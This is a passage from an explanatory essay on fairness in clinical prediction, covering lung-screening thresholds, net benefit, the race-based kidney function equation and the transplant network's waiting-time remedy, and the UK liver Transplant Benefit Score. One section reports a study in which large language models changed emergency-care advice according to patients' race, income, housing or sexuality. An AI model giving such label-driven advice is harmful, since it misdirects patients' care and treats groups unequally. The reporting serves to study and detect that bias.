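| Threshold needed for equal shares of missed cancers | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

If every group were screened at the white rate of 62%, doctors would have to scan about 26 more in every 100 Hispanic people and 27 more in every 100 Asian people. These additional people all have risks between 1.2% and 2%, so a scan would on average do them more harm than good. Doctors would also stop scanning 12 in every 100 Black people, whose risks are between 2% and 2.6% and who would on average have benefited. Nothing would change for white people. A rule meant to protect minorities would therefore make all three minority groups worse off.

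Equalising missed cancers makes every group worse off, though it seems more sensible because a false negative rate of 44% for Hispanic people looks alarming. Doctors would need the thresholds in the last row to bring every group's rate to about 15%. Hispanic and Asian people would again get scans that are not worthwhile for them, and both Black and white people would lose some useful scans this time. Both rules take scans away from Black people, even though Black men have the highest rates of lung cancer in the United States.

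The 44% is misleading because a group's false negative rate depends on how risk is distributed among its members, as well as on how good the model is. If everyone in a group had a risk of exactly 1.5%, and the model predicted this correctly, 15 in every 1,000 would get cancer but none would reach the threshold. The false negative rate would be 100%, even though the model had made no correctable error. Hispanic participants in the trial generally had lower risks, so a larger share of their cancers occurred in people whose risk had seemed too low to justify a scan.

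Setting different thresholds for different groups also means placing a different value on finding a cancer in each group. By the odds formula from the first section, a threshold of 2% means accepting up to 49 needless scans to find one cancer. Under the thresholds that equalise misses, that limit is about 90 needless scans for a Hispanic person's cancer and 42 for a Black person's. Few people would defend that difference if asked directly.

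### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the correct flags and the false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of correct flags (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives), n the number of people and p the threshold. The last fraction is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct flag.

The ward alarm in the first section flagged 80 patients correctly and 70 wrongly out of 1,000. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm subtracts one ninth of what a correct flag adds, so the net benefit is 80/1,000 − 70/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.072. This is the same net benefit as finding 72 deteriorating patients with no false alarms. When the hospital flagged 250 patients, it found 90 and gave 160 false alarms. The net benefit was still 0.072, because the 90 extra false alarms cancelled out the benefit of finding ten more patients.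 Flagging all 1,000 gives 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9 = 0, the same as flagging nobody.

The formula can also be used to estimate the size of the losses in the screening example. If the rule for equal rates adds 1,000 Hispanic people with an average risk of 1.6%, 16 of them have cancer and 984 do not, so the scans are worth 16 − 984/49, or about −4 cancers found. If the rule removes 1,000 Black people with an average risk of 2.3%, the loss is 23 − 977/49, or about 3. These losses are real but fairly small for the number of decisions changed, because people close to the threshold have little to gain or lose from a scan.

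Coots and colleagues conclude that developers should judge models by their results for people, an approach philosophers call consequentialism, and choose the one with the greatest total benefit. They admit that agreeing on how to measure benefit is hard when patients, doctors and payers want different things.

### Net benefit by group

A hospital that wants to know whether a model helps the worse-off group cannot simply calculate net benefit for each group. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in all of them, though it is clearly worse for a group in which the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by including how healthy each group is to begin with:

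subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit.

Here π is the share of the group who would develop the disease without help, and λ (unrelated to the penalty above) measures how well the treatment works, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A group scores 1 if the disease does not burden it at all, and 0 if everyone in it is ill and untreated.

They tried the measure on 477,558 British volunteers aged 40 to 70, with a model that invites people to a diet and exercise programme if their five-year risk of type 2 diabetes is above 15%. In an earlier trial, such a programme cut new cases by 58%, so λ is 0.58. The table gives the scores per 10,000 people.

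| Group | Nobody invited | Model used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the group with the most diabetes gained most. The gap between white and Asian people fell from 421 to 373 without anyone imposing parity. Inviting people by risk tends to have this effect because it directs the most help to the groups in which the disease is most common.

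For comparison, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested a policy of inviting a random 5% of each group, which satisfies both equal allocation and equal sensitivity. It narrowed the gap too, but by harming both groups. According to their formula, white people lose about 44 per 10,000 and Asian people about 30, because fewer of the invitations to Asian people are wasted. (The preprint puts the narrowing at 25 instead of 14, apparently because it leaves out the 0.58.)

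The second test was of lung screening at a 1.5% threshold, with people grouped by neighbourhood deprivation. The most deprived fifth gained 5 per 10,000, more than any other group, but the gap between the most and least deprived fell only from 42 to 38. On the figures used, screening reduced deaths among people who already had cancer by about a fifth, but it could not prevent the smoking and other conditions that made cancer more common in poor areas.

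### How egalitarians can reply

The case against parity depends on the scores being accurate. If Hispanic people's true risks were two-thirds higher than their scores, a score of 1.2% would mean a real risk of 2%, and the lower threshold would be correct. One version of the British diabetes model made this kind of error. It ignored ethnicity and underestimated risk for Asian and Black people, and the Asian group gained 32 per 10,000 less from it than from the version in the table. Label bias can hide such errors from a calibration check.

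This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but parity is an unreliable way to correct them. If the lung model underestimated risk for Black people, more of them would need scans, but equal rates would give them fewer. A gap is more useful as a warning that a model may be treating groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity tests for this purpose, but object to choosing the model that eliminates the gap.

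The threshold can also be challenged, because it reflects somebody's judgement about how many needless scans are justified to find one cancer. For the diabetes programme, it is unclear how much an unnecessary place on an exercise course harms anyone. If the 15% threshold mainly reflects what the health service can afford, much of the "harm" that random invitations did to each group was a cost to the budget. A service that put a higher value on finding cancers could reasonably lower the threshold, but that is a reason to lower it for everyone.

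An egalitarian's wish to give priority to a disadvantaged group does not justify a lower screening threshold for that group. If we count a disadvantaged person's benefits double, we have to count the harms double too, because they fall on the same person. The balance between benefits and harms stays the same, so the threshold does not change.

Giving priority to the worse-off can change the answer when scans are scarce, because scanning one person means not scanning another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered a service that can scan only 3% of people, when just under 5% are above the threshold. It could scan the people at highest risk wherever they live, or use a lower threshold in the most deprived areas and a higher one elsewhere. Going as far as possible towards the second policy gained the most deprived fifth 4.2 per 10,000 and reduced the population average by 0.8 per 10,000.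 If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else lost about 2 per 10,000 on average. The change is then worth making if a benefit to the most deprived counts roughly twice as much as a benefit to anyone else, which many people who hold the priority view would accept. A health service that looked only at total benefit would not consider it. Coots and colleagues allow for such choices where resources are scarce, provided that policymakers make them openly.

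Relational egalitarians think levelling down can be right or wrong, depending on what it expresses. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two American cases. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, which left everyone without a pool and also insulted Black residents. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model that works well only for white patients, to put pressure on the company to improve it. The drawback of this tactic in medicine is that patients whom the model would have helped have to wait.

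Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard instead of equality, so that a developer gains nothing by lowering any group's figure. In their test on the income data, ordinary parity raised the rate of favourable decisions for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate brought women up to the men's level and left the men's rate unchanged. Overall accuracy was lower, because the software had to reverse decisions about women that it had made with fairly high confidence. A service can keep more of the accuracy by setting the minimum below full parity. Coots and colleagues cite a similar proposal for lung screening by Rebecca Landy and others, under which minorities would be screened at rates at least as high as the white rate, so Black people would keep all their scans.

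Setting a minimum rate for every group avoids levelling down, but it does not guarantee that anyone benefits. If every group in the lung example must have at least 85% of its cancers flagged, Black and white people already meet the minimum and lose nothing. Hispanic and Asian people still need thresholds of about 1.1% and 1.3%, so they still get scans that on average harm them. Raising a group's rate does not necessarily improve its health, and Grote and Keeling argue in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice* that equalising accuracy cannot by itself make a model fair. The remedy depends on why the rate was low. If the lung model misses Hispanic people's cancers because it learned from too few Hispanic patients, better data could find more of those cancers without more needless scans. If it misses them because they mostly occur in people at low risk, changing the threshold will not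 help, but a better scan or a less harmful biopsy might.

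## When may a model take account of race, and must past errors be repaired?

Until about 2021, American laboratory reports usually gave two kidney function scores from a single blood test, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. The score helped decide when a patient could start waiting for a transplant. The national transplant network has since banned the use of race-based scores and ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients lost. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes this effort as unprecedented.

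### Two scores from one blood test

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring it directly is slow. In the study reported in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021), staff injected a tracer, waited at least an hour and then collected a series of timed urine and blood samples. Laboratories therefore usually calculate an estimated rate (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A normal result for an adult under 60 is above 90 millilitres a minute. People below 15 eventually need a transplant or regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

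*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the equation now recommended in the United States, which dates from 2021:

eGFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The power α (−0.302 for men, −0.241 for women) affects the result only when creatinine is low. For a 54-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, C/κ is 4, so his eGFR is 142 × 4^−1.2 × 0.9938^54, or 19.2.

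The 2009 version had slightly different constants and one more step, which multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The same man would have had these scores:

| Equation | Score | Low enough to start waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 18 | Yes |
| 2009, if he is Black | 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 | No |
| 2021 | 19.2 | Yes |

The last column depends on an eGFR cut-off of 20. According to Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, a briefing paper for the transplant network's board, an adult on the list starts to build up waiting time when the eGFR is 20 or less, or when dialysis begins. Patients who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's score had to fall to 17.3 on the scale used for everyone else before waiting time began to build up. An older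 equation had a larger multiplier, 1.21.

The multipliers came from studies in which Black participants had higher blood creatinine than other people with the same measured GFR. Researchers attributed this to greater average muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call that explanation a misconception unsupported by evidence.

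### Was the multiplier inaccurate?

A difference in creatinine can be real even if the usual explanation for it is wrong. Coots and colleagues say that researchers included the multiplier to make the estimates match measured kidney function in both groups, and that it largely succeeded. Without it, the old equation typically made Black patients look sicker than they were.

Zelnick and colleagues, by contrast, found that estimates near the transplant cut-off were closer to measured values, on average, without the multiplier. They compared estimates with direct measurements for 311 Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. On average, the estimates were 3.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.7 too low without it. Among patients measured at 20 to 25, they were 5.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it.

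These figures probably exaggerate the multiplier's error. Estimates are imprecise, so if researchers pick out people whose measured value is low, the estimates for those people will tend to look too high whichever equation they use. The reverse happens at the upper end. Among patients measured at 40 to 45, the multiplier gave almost exactly the right average, and leaving it out gave results 5.9 too low. A doctor who has only the estimate needs the opposite comparison, which is what the direct measurements average among Black patients with an estimate of 20. (The paper also reports that the estimates correlated better with the measurements when the multiplier was left out, 0.75 against 0.61. That cannot be right for the same set of patients, because multiplying every score by 1.159 does not change a correlation.)

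The effect on waiting is clearer than the effect on accuracy. Zelnick and colleagues followed 1,616 Black patients who began with a score of at least 20. The median time to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 without it.

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force to decide what to do. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and then recommended the 2021 equation, whose developers had left race out and recalculated the other constants. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that they did not simply delete the multiplier because doing so would have underestimated Black adults' kidney function by more. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the new equation tends to put Black people's kidney function slightly too low and everyone else's slightly too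 high. The estimates for the man of 54 fit this pattern, since the new equation gives 19.2, which lies between the old equation's 18 without the multiplier and 20.9 with it.

Using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, could avoid this compromise because its level does not seem to depend on race. Coots and colleagues report that an equation using it is approximately calibrated for both groups. But the test is fairly expensive, and many places do not offer it.

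### The ban and the order to restore time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant waiting lists, approved its ban on race-based equations on 27 June 2022. The ban took effect on 27 July and applied only to new calculations, so patients already on the list kept their late start dates.

The board approved a remedy for Black kidney transplant candidates on 5 December 2022. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) gives its start date as 5 January 2023. Every kidney transplant programme then had until 3 January 2024 to tell all its patients about the policy, check its whole list and apply for the waiting time owed to Black candidates. The committees behind the plan had first proposed making it voluntary because they expected large programmes to object to the work, but most of the comments they received favoured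 making it compulsory.

To qualify, a Black candidate needs an old test result that was above 20 with the race multiplier and would have been 20 or less without it. Poff's example is a patient who scored 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it. The network moves the start of that patient's waiting time back to the date of the test. Scores of 14 and 11 do not qualify, because both are below the cut-off, so the multiplier made no difference on that date. The committees rejected giving everyone the same amount of time because some people had lost a few weeks and others many years.

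The choice of race-free equation can decide whether a patient qualifies. If our man of 54 had once scored 22 under the 2009 equation, deleting the multiplier would give 19, which qualifies, but the 2021 equation would give 20.2, which does not. OPTN's *eGFR Webinar Q&A Themes* allows programmes to use any equation without race, or a laboratory report that shows both old scores. A programme that wants to help its patients will therefore look for the old report. Allowing this choice is generous, but it departs from giving people exactly what they would have had under the new rules.

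### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 9 March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that they studied 181,314 adults on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. In that time 21,119 people received credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21.2. This is a large gain when the usual wait is three to five years. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the people who received credit had received a kidney.

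The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a figure before and after a change. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate for all other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month.

HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* quotes Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, who thinks the gains flattened because the policy had repaid "a historical debt". A one-time credit would produce a temporary rise, but that does not explain why the rate fell just as fast for people who had received no credit. Something else was probably affecting the whole waiting list.

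The lack of a significant loss for other patients is surprising when kidneys are so scarce. Ebony Boulware, a kidney disease researcher who was not involved in the study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. There were about 2.2 other candidates for each Black candidate, so by a rough calculation, if every extra kidney for Black candidates had come from the others, the others' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval for their change runs from −1.8 to 0.7, so a complete transfer is unlikely, but a partial one is possible. HCPLive prints the estimate as 0.6, probably omitting a minus sign, since the middle of the interval is about −0.6. Because the total number of transplants was also growing, other patients could have kept their old rate and still received fewer kidneys than they would have without the policy.

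Lyden, Miller and colleagues reported similar results in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, which followed 166,099 candidates up to March 2024. Transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black adults but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups.

Simple before-and-after figures are less reliable. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that a Black patient's chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the ban. The chance for Asian patients, whom the old multiplier had never affected, rose by about the same amount, from 18.0% to 21.3%. The share of new Black candidates whose test results were low enough to start their waiting time on joining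 the list rose from 35% to 46%, and fewer had to rely on having started dialysis. This is a clearer sign that the policies had an effect.

### Who was missed

Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received waiting-time credit in the first year, according to Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients*. That is a share of all Black listings, including those of many patients who were never owed credit. Some, for instance, first learned that they had kidney disease when their kidneys failed, so no laboratory had ever given them a misleading score. The share of eligible patients who received credit is much harder to establish, because the proof of eligibility is an old test result that often nobody can find.

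Obayemi and colleagues looked for the missing patients at a large transplant centre in Chicago. The network had sent the centre a list of 274 Black candidates. The paper describes them all as eligible, but the list seems to include everyone registered as Black on the centre's waiting list.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the centre's records | 104 |
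| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 104 include people who never had a qualifying result and people whose result was in another clinic's files. Results can be scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and private laboratories, and some health systems have reportedly erased the old race-based scores. Two other hospitals with similar published figures gave credit to 26% and 54% of their candidates. The difference may partly reflect how thoroughly each hospital searched.

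Requiring old records also makes the remedy less fair among the people it is meant to help. Schold points out that patients with better access to care probably had more tests on file. A patient who could not afford to see a doctor in 2015 has no test results from that time to show the network, even if their kidneys were just as bad. Past access to care distorts this count of lost time much as it distorted the cost-based scores for care management.

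The network at first required little proof that programmes had searched properly. Poff (2022) describes a proposal to make each programme submit a full list of the Black candidates it had judged eligible or ineligible. The committees dropped the proposal because collecting new data would have required another round of consultation. They accepted a signed statement that the work was done instead. In 2025 they proposed tighter rules. Programmes would need a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race and for deciding which records to search. They would also have to tell patients whether they had found any evidence, and tell those who had applied for credit the result within ten working days. OPTN (2025) set 11 September 2026 as the deadline for informing everyone who had joined the list since January 2024.

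### Repair as a kind of justice

The theories in the second section are about how to share out a treatment from now on. Aristotle distinguished this from corrective justice, which gives people back what they have wrongly lost. Applying one rather than the other can change which patient comes first. Suppose Gus has four years of waiting time and Hal has three, but Hal lost two more because of the multiplier. Restoring those years gives Hal five and puts him ahead. A doctor who wanted to treat the sickest first, or to gain the most years of life, would have no reason to look at Hal's old test results.

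Waiting time is unusually easy to restore because the network can change a date in its computer. Deciding who should bear the loss is harder. In an ordinary court case the party at fault pays, and a patient has sued the network over the old equation. But when the network restores waiting time, the people who wrote and used the equation lose nothing, while Gus, who has done nothing wrong, moves down the list. Still, Gus was ahead of Hal only because of the multiplier. Someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle usually has to return it, and Gus's claim to his old place seems no stronger.

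Strict corrective justice would put each person where they would have been without the error. The policy falls short of this for many people, including those who died while waiting or never reached the list. Others may have missed early treatment because their scores looked reassuring, and changing a date cannot make up for that.

The remedy may also give some Black patients too much waiting time. Normally, a low score counts only from the day a patient joins the list. Suppose two patients who are not on dialysis each had a race-free score of 19 in 2020 but joined the list in 2022. The white patient's waiting time starts in 2022, but the Black patient's can start in 2020 because the race-adjusted score reported then was 22. This assumes that a correct score would have put the Black patient on the list at once, although patients of every race are sometimes referred late. Some committee members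 raised that problem when they discussed patients already on dialysis. The others replied that the inflated score may itself have caused the late referral, and the committees settled on requiring the two scores to fall on either side of 20.

A deeper objection is that if the multiplier was accurate on average, as Coots and colleagues believe, a typical Black patient with a score of 20.9 really did have a GFR of about 20.9 and was owed nothing. The best answer holds whether or not the multiplier was accurate. Since July 2022, waiting time has started for every new patient at a race-free score of 20, and restoring lost time gives earlier patients the same starting point.

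The network removed race from its equations and, five months later, made race a condition of getting credit. These decisions are consistent because race serves a different purpose in each. The old equation used race as a proxy for something about the patient's body, while the remedy uses it to help identify the people to whom laboratories had applied the multiplier. Under OPTN's guidance, a Black candidate whose doctors never used a race-based score gets no credit.

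### Should race be an input at all?

Kidney function was one of many examples in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an influential 2020 article by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones. They argued that adjusting medical formulas for race could direct attention and resources towards white patients. They wanted developers to ask, before including race, whether good evidence supports the adjustment, whether the difference has a plausible cause, and whether the adjustment would reduce unfair differences in health or increase them.

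Deciding whether a model should use race is often hard because race is a social category that may stand in for income, stress, access to care or something nobody has measured. Coots and colleagues describe a calculator that predicted whether a woman who had once had a caesarean could give birth vaginally. It predicted lower chances for Black and Hispanic women than for white women, which matched past results. But if those results partly reflected worse care, the calculator could discourage women from attempting a vaginal birth because hospitals had treated others like them poorly. Its developers later produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, though they did not report its accuracy for each group.

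Data can also mislead when they come from unusual patients. An American heart failure score predicted a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients, which could make them seem less in need of intensive care. This may be because the Black patients in the data had better access to specialists than most Black patients do. Coots and colleagues advise against using the score in hospitals that serve patients very different from those in the data.

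Charles Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani made the opposite case in 2023, in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. Their argument concerns a doctor who wants the best result for the patient in the room. Let *x* be the other facts about the patient, *r* the patient's race, and U(*d*, *x*, *r*) the expected benefit of decision *d*. Then, averaging over the races of patients who share the same *x*,

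average of [max over *d* of U(*d*, *x*, *r*)] ≥ max over *d* of [average of U(*d*, *x*, *r*)].

The left side is what doctors can achieve if they know *r*, and the right side is what they can achieve if they must treat everyone with the same *x* alike. The left side is never smaller, because a doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it. Suppose screening for a disease is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, and two patients of the same age and weight have risks of 2% and 0.8%. A formula without race might give both 1.4%, so the first patient would miss a useful test.

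The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the predictions are accurate for each group and that using race does no harm of its own. Either assumption can be wrong. A patient may trust a doctor less after learning that race changed the advice, and formulas that include race may encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct.

The benefit of including race may also be small. Coots and colleagues trained two simple diabetes models on about 18,000 Americans, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people. Yet 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that a test would make little difference to them. Including race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Leaving race out therefore does little damage in this example,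 which weakens the case for including it.

Developers can sometimes replace race with a measure of what it stood in for. The American Heart Association's newer heart disease equations, PREVENT, leave out race and can include a measure of deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. Their developers report good calibration for Black people. Switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for cholesterol or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than white adults. The older equations overestimated risk in every group, so losing eligibility would not necessarily harm patients.

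### Shared decisions and rationing

In 2024 a panel of 14 experts led by Keren Ladin and David Kent agreed on 31 points of guidance, known as GUIDE, after five rounds of discussion and voting. The panel treated race as a social construct but accepted that it can still help to predict an outcome. It also distinguished decisions that a doctor and patient share from the rationing of scarce resources.

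The distinction matters because a more accurate prediction usually helps the patient in a shared decision, but in rationing it can move a disadvantaged patient down the list. Someone then has to decide whether that is fair. GUIDE also points out that two principles against discrimination can conflict. The first forbids sorting people by race at all, while the second forbids practices that keep a group disadvantaged and may require attention to race. The ban on race-based equations satisfies both principles, but the order to restore waiting time satisfies only the second.

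Kidney function is a difficult case because doctors use the same estimate for diagnosis, drug doses and transplant decisions. If the estimate is too low, a patient may get an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug, and if it is too high, they may wait longer for a transplant. Coots and colleagues object to using an equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function as a way of getting them more transplants, and would rather have policymakers decide openly how much priority to give. To follow that advice, a health service could use the most accurate estimate available for diagnosis and drug doses, ideally with cystatin C, and set a separate rule for the waiting list. But patients and doctors would again have to understand why one person has two kidney function estimates.

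### When nobody chose the multiplier

Everyone could see the figure 1.159 and argue about it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has no such figure, but a patient's identity can still change its advice. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same medical details. One version had no personal label, and the other 31 described the patient by race, income, housing, sexuality or a similar trait.

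The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as having low or middle incomes.

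More care is not always better. An unnecessary psychiatric assessment, for example, can insult a patient and delay treatment for the real problem. These results therefore cannot be described simply as neglect of disadvantaged patients. Some differences in advice could be justified if a trait changed the risk of a disease, but nobody had estimated these adjustments from patient data or checked them against it, so they would fail the first of Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones's questions.

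The nine models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A hospital can test its own system by repeating the method, changing only the label and counting how often the advice changes. Removing a bias is harder than finding it, because deleting personal details from the record would hide some facts that matter, such as homelessness when a doctor is deciding whether a patient can safely go home.

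## Who should come first when there are too few livers or intensive care beds?

Waiting time counts for very little on the British liver list, though it matters a great deal for American kidney patients. Since March 2018, a computer has ranked most adults on the British list each time a suitable liver becomes available, according to how much longer each is likely to live with it than without it. This difference is called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the public body's two aims for the system: to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

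The designers considered three ways to rank patients, which the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains to people on the waiting list. Ranking by need would put the sickest first. Ranking by utility would put first the person expected to live longest after the operation, who would often be less ill. Ranking by benefit gives the liver to the person who would gain the most extra days of life from it. The designers chose benefit because it seemed to balance need and utility.

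### From two predictions to one score

The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre and the doctors there choose the recipient. Children, people whose liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate lists with higher priority. About one in ten of the remaining livers, chosen at random, goes to a list of patients with less common conditions, for whom waiting time does count.

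The rest go by score. For each patient with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, one statistical model estimates the chance of being alive at each point in the next five years without a transplant. Another estimates the same chances with the particular liver on offer, so a patient's score changes from donor to donor. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, count 28 facts about the donor and the patient among the inputs. If S₀(t) is the chance of being alive at time t without the transplant and S₁(t) the chance with it, then

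score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to be alive during those five years (1,826 days). A patient expected to live for 1,600 of those days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the doctors turn it down, it goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

The computer's choice is often not final. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 4,419 livers reached the scored list between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding a few months of the pandemic. Surgeons transplanted 2,389 of them into patients the computer had selected. These transplants made up a little over a third of all British liver transplants from deceased donors in the period.

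### The years after the fifth

Suppose Ida is 30 and Jon is 65. Without a transplant, Ida will live 3 years and Jon 1. With one, Ida will live 35 years and Jon 12. The table shows how many years each gains from a transplant, depending on when we stop counting.

| Years counted | Ida's gain | Jon's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Jon |
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Jon |
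| 20 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Ida |
| No limit | 35 − 3 = 32 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Ida |

The five-year limit leaves out 30 of Ida's 32 years. Doubling the limit would not help her. Both patients would survive the full ten years with a transplant, so their ranking would depend only on who would die sooner without one. In this example, Ida comes first only if we count more than 14 years.

Narayanan and colleagues report that the developers chose a five-year limit because they lacked data from longer follow-up. A patient group had objected in 2015, well before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients.

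The effect is large in real patients. Researchers in Edinburgh calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002 and who were ill enough to join the waiting list. They filled gaps in the records with synthetic data. People aged 60 or over were no sicker than people aged 25 to 49 on the British, European or American severity scales, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high.

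| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant, out of 1,826 | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the middle row. Narayanan and colleagues point out that survival with a transplant looks about the same for most patients when it is counted only up to five years, so it hardly affects the ranking. As a result, the scheme has mostly ranked people by need, although it was designed to rank them by benefit.

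Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. That is probably a slight exaggeration. In the Edinburgh figures, a quarter of the younger patients scored above 1,095, but three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Many of the younger patients would have needed a British severity score above 60 to have a good chance of an offer, while some older ones could have had that chance with a score below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

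It is also uncertain whether the younger patients have an extra 600 days. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. One likely source of bias is that doctors in the past tended to give transplants to the sickest patients, and the data can't show how long those patients would have survived without one.

### Should Jon go first anyway?

A utilitarian who counts whole lifetimes would give this liver to Ida, and so would someone who accepts the fair innings argument. But Ida can wait three years and Jon cannot, and there will be other livers. If Jon gets this one and Ida gets another in time, both will live.

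How good this argument is depends on Ida's chances. Let *p* be her chance of getting another liver before she dies if Jon takes this one, and *q* be Jon's chance if she takes it. Treating Jon first gains 11 + 32*p* years on average, and treating Ida first 32 + 11*q*. If *q* is 50%, Jon should go first only if *p* is above about 83%. That is demanding but not absurd, since more than 70% of people on the British list have a transplant within a few years. But Ida's chance may be lower, because the score keeps placing her behind newly listed older patients until she becomes very ill herself.

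Egalitarians can partly approve of the scheme because, after it began, death rates on the list became about equal across age groups, as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. On the priority view, Jon has the stronger claim if being worse off means dying sooner, but Ida does if we compare whole lives. Luck egalitarians might also side with Ida. Trivedi's patients thought the scores especially unfair because younger people have often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while older people's disease is more often caused by drinking. But age is a poor guide to responsibility, and a 65-year-old man with an inherited disease could fairly object to being treated as a drinker.

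Narayanan and colleagues argue that using predictive models brings in utilitarian ethics, because other moral considerations are hard to quantify. The liver score seems a poor example of this. By their own account, it mostly measures who will die soonest, so a consistent utilitarian would want it changed.

### Has the scheme saved lives?

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients, guided by how ill they were. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the new scheme's designers chose its rule in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The designers used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who in a separate set of patients would have received each liver if the service had ranked people by need,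 by survival after a transplant, or by the difference between survival after a transplant and survival on the list. They compared deaths on the list and years of life under each rule, and judged that ranking by the difference was best.

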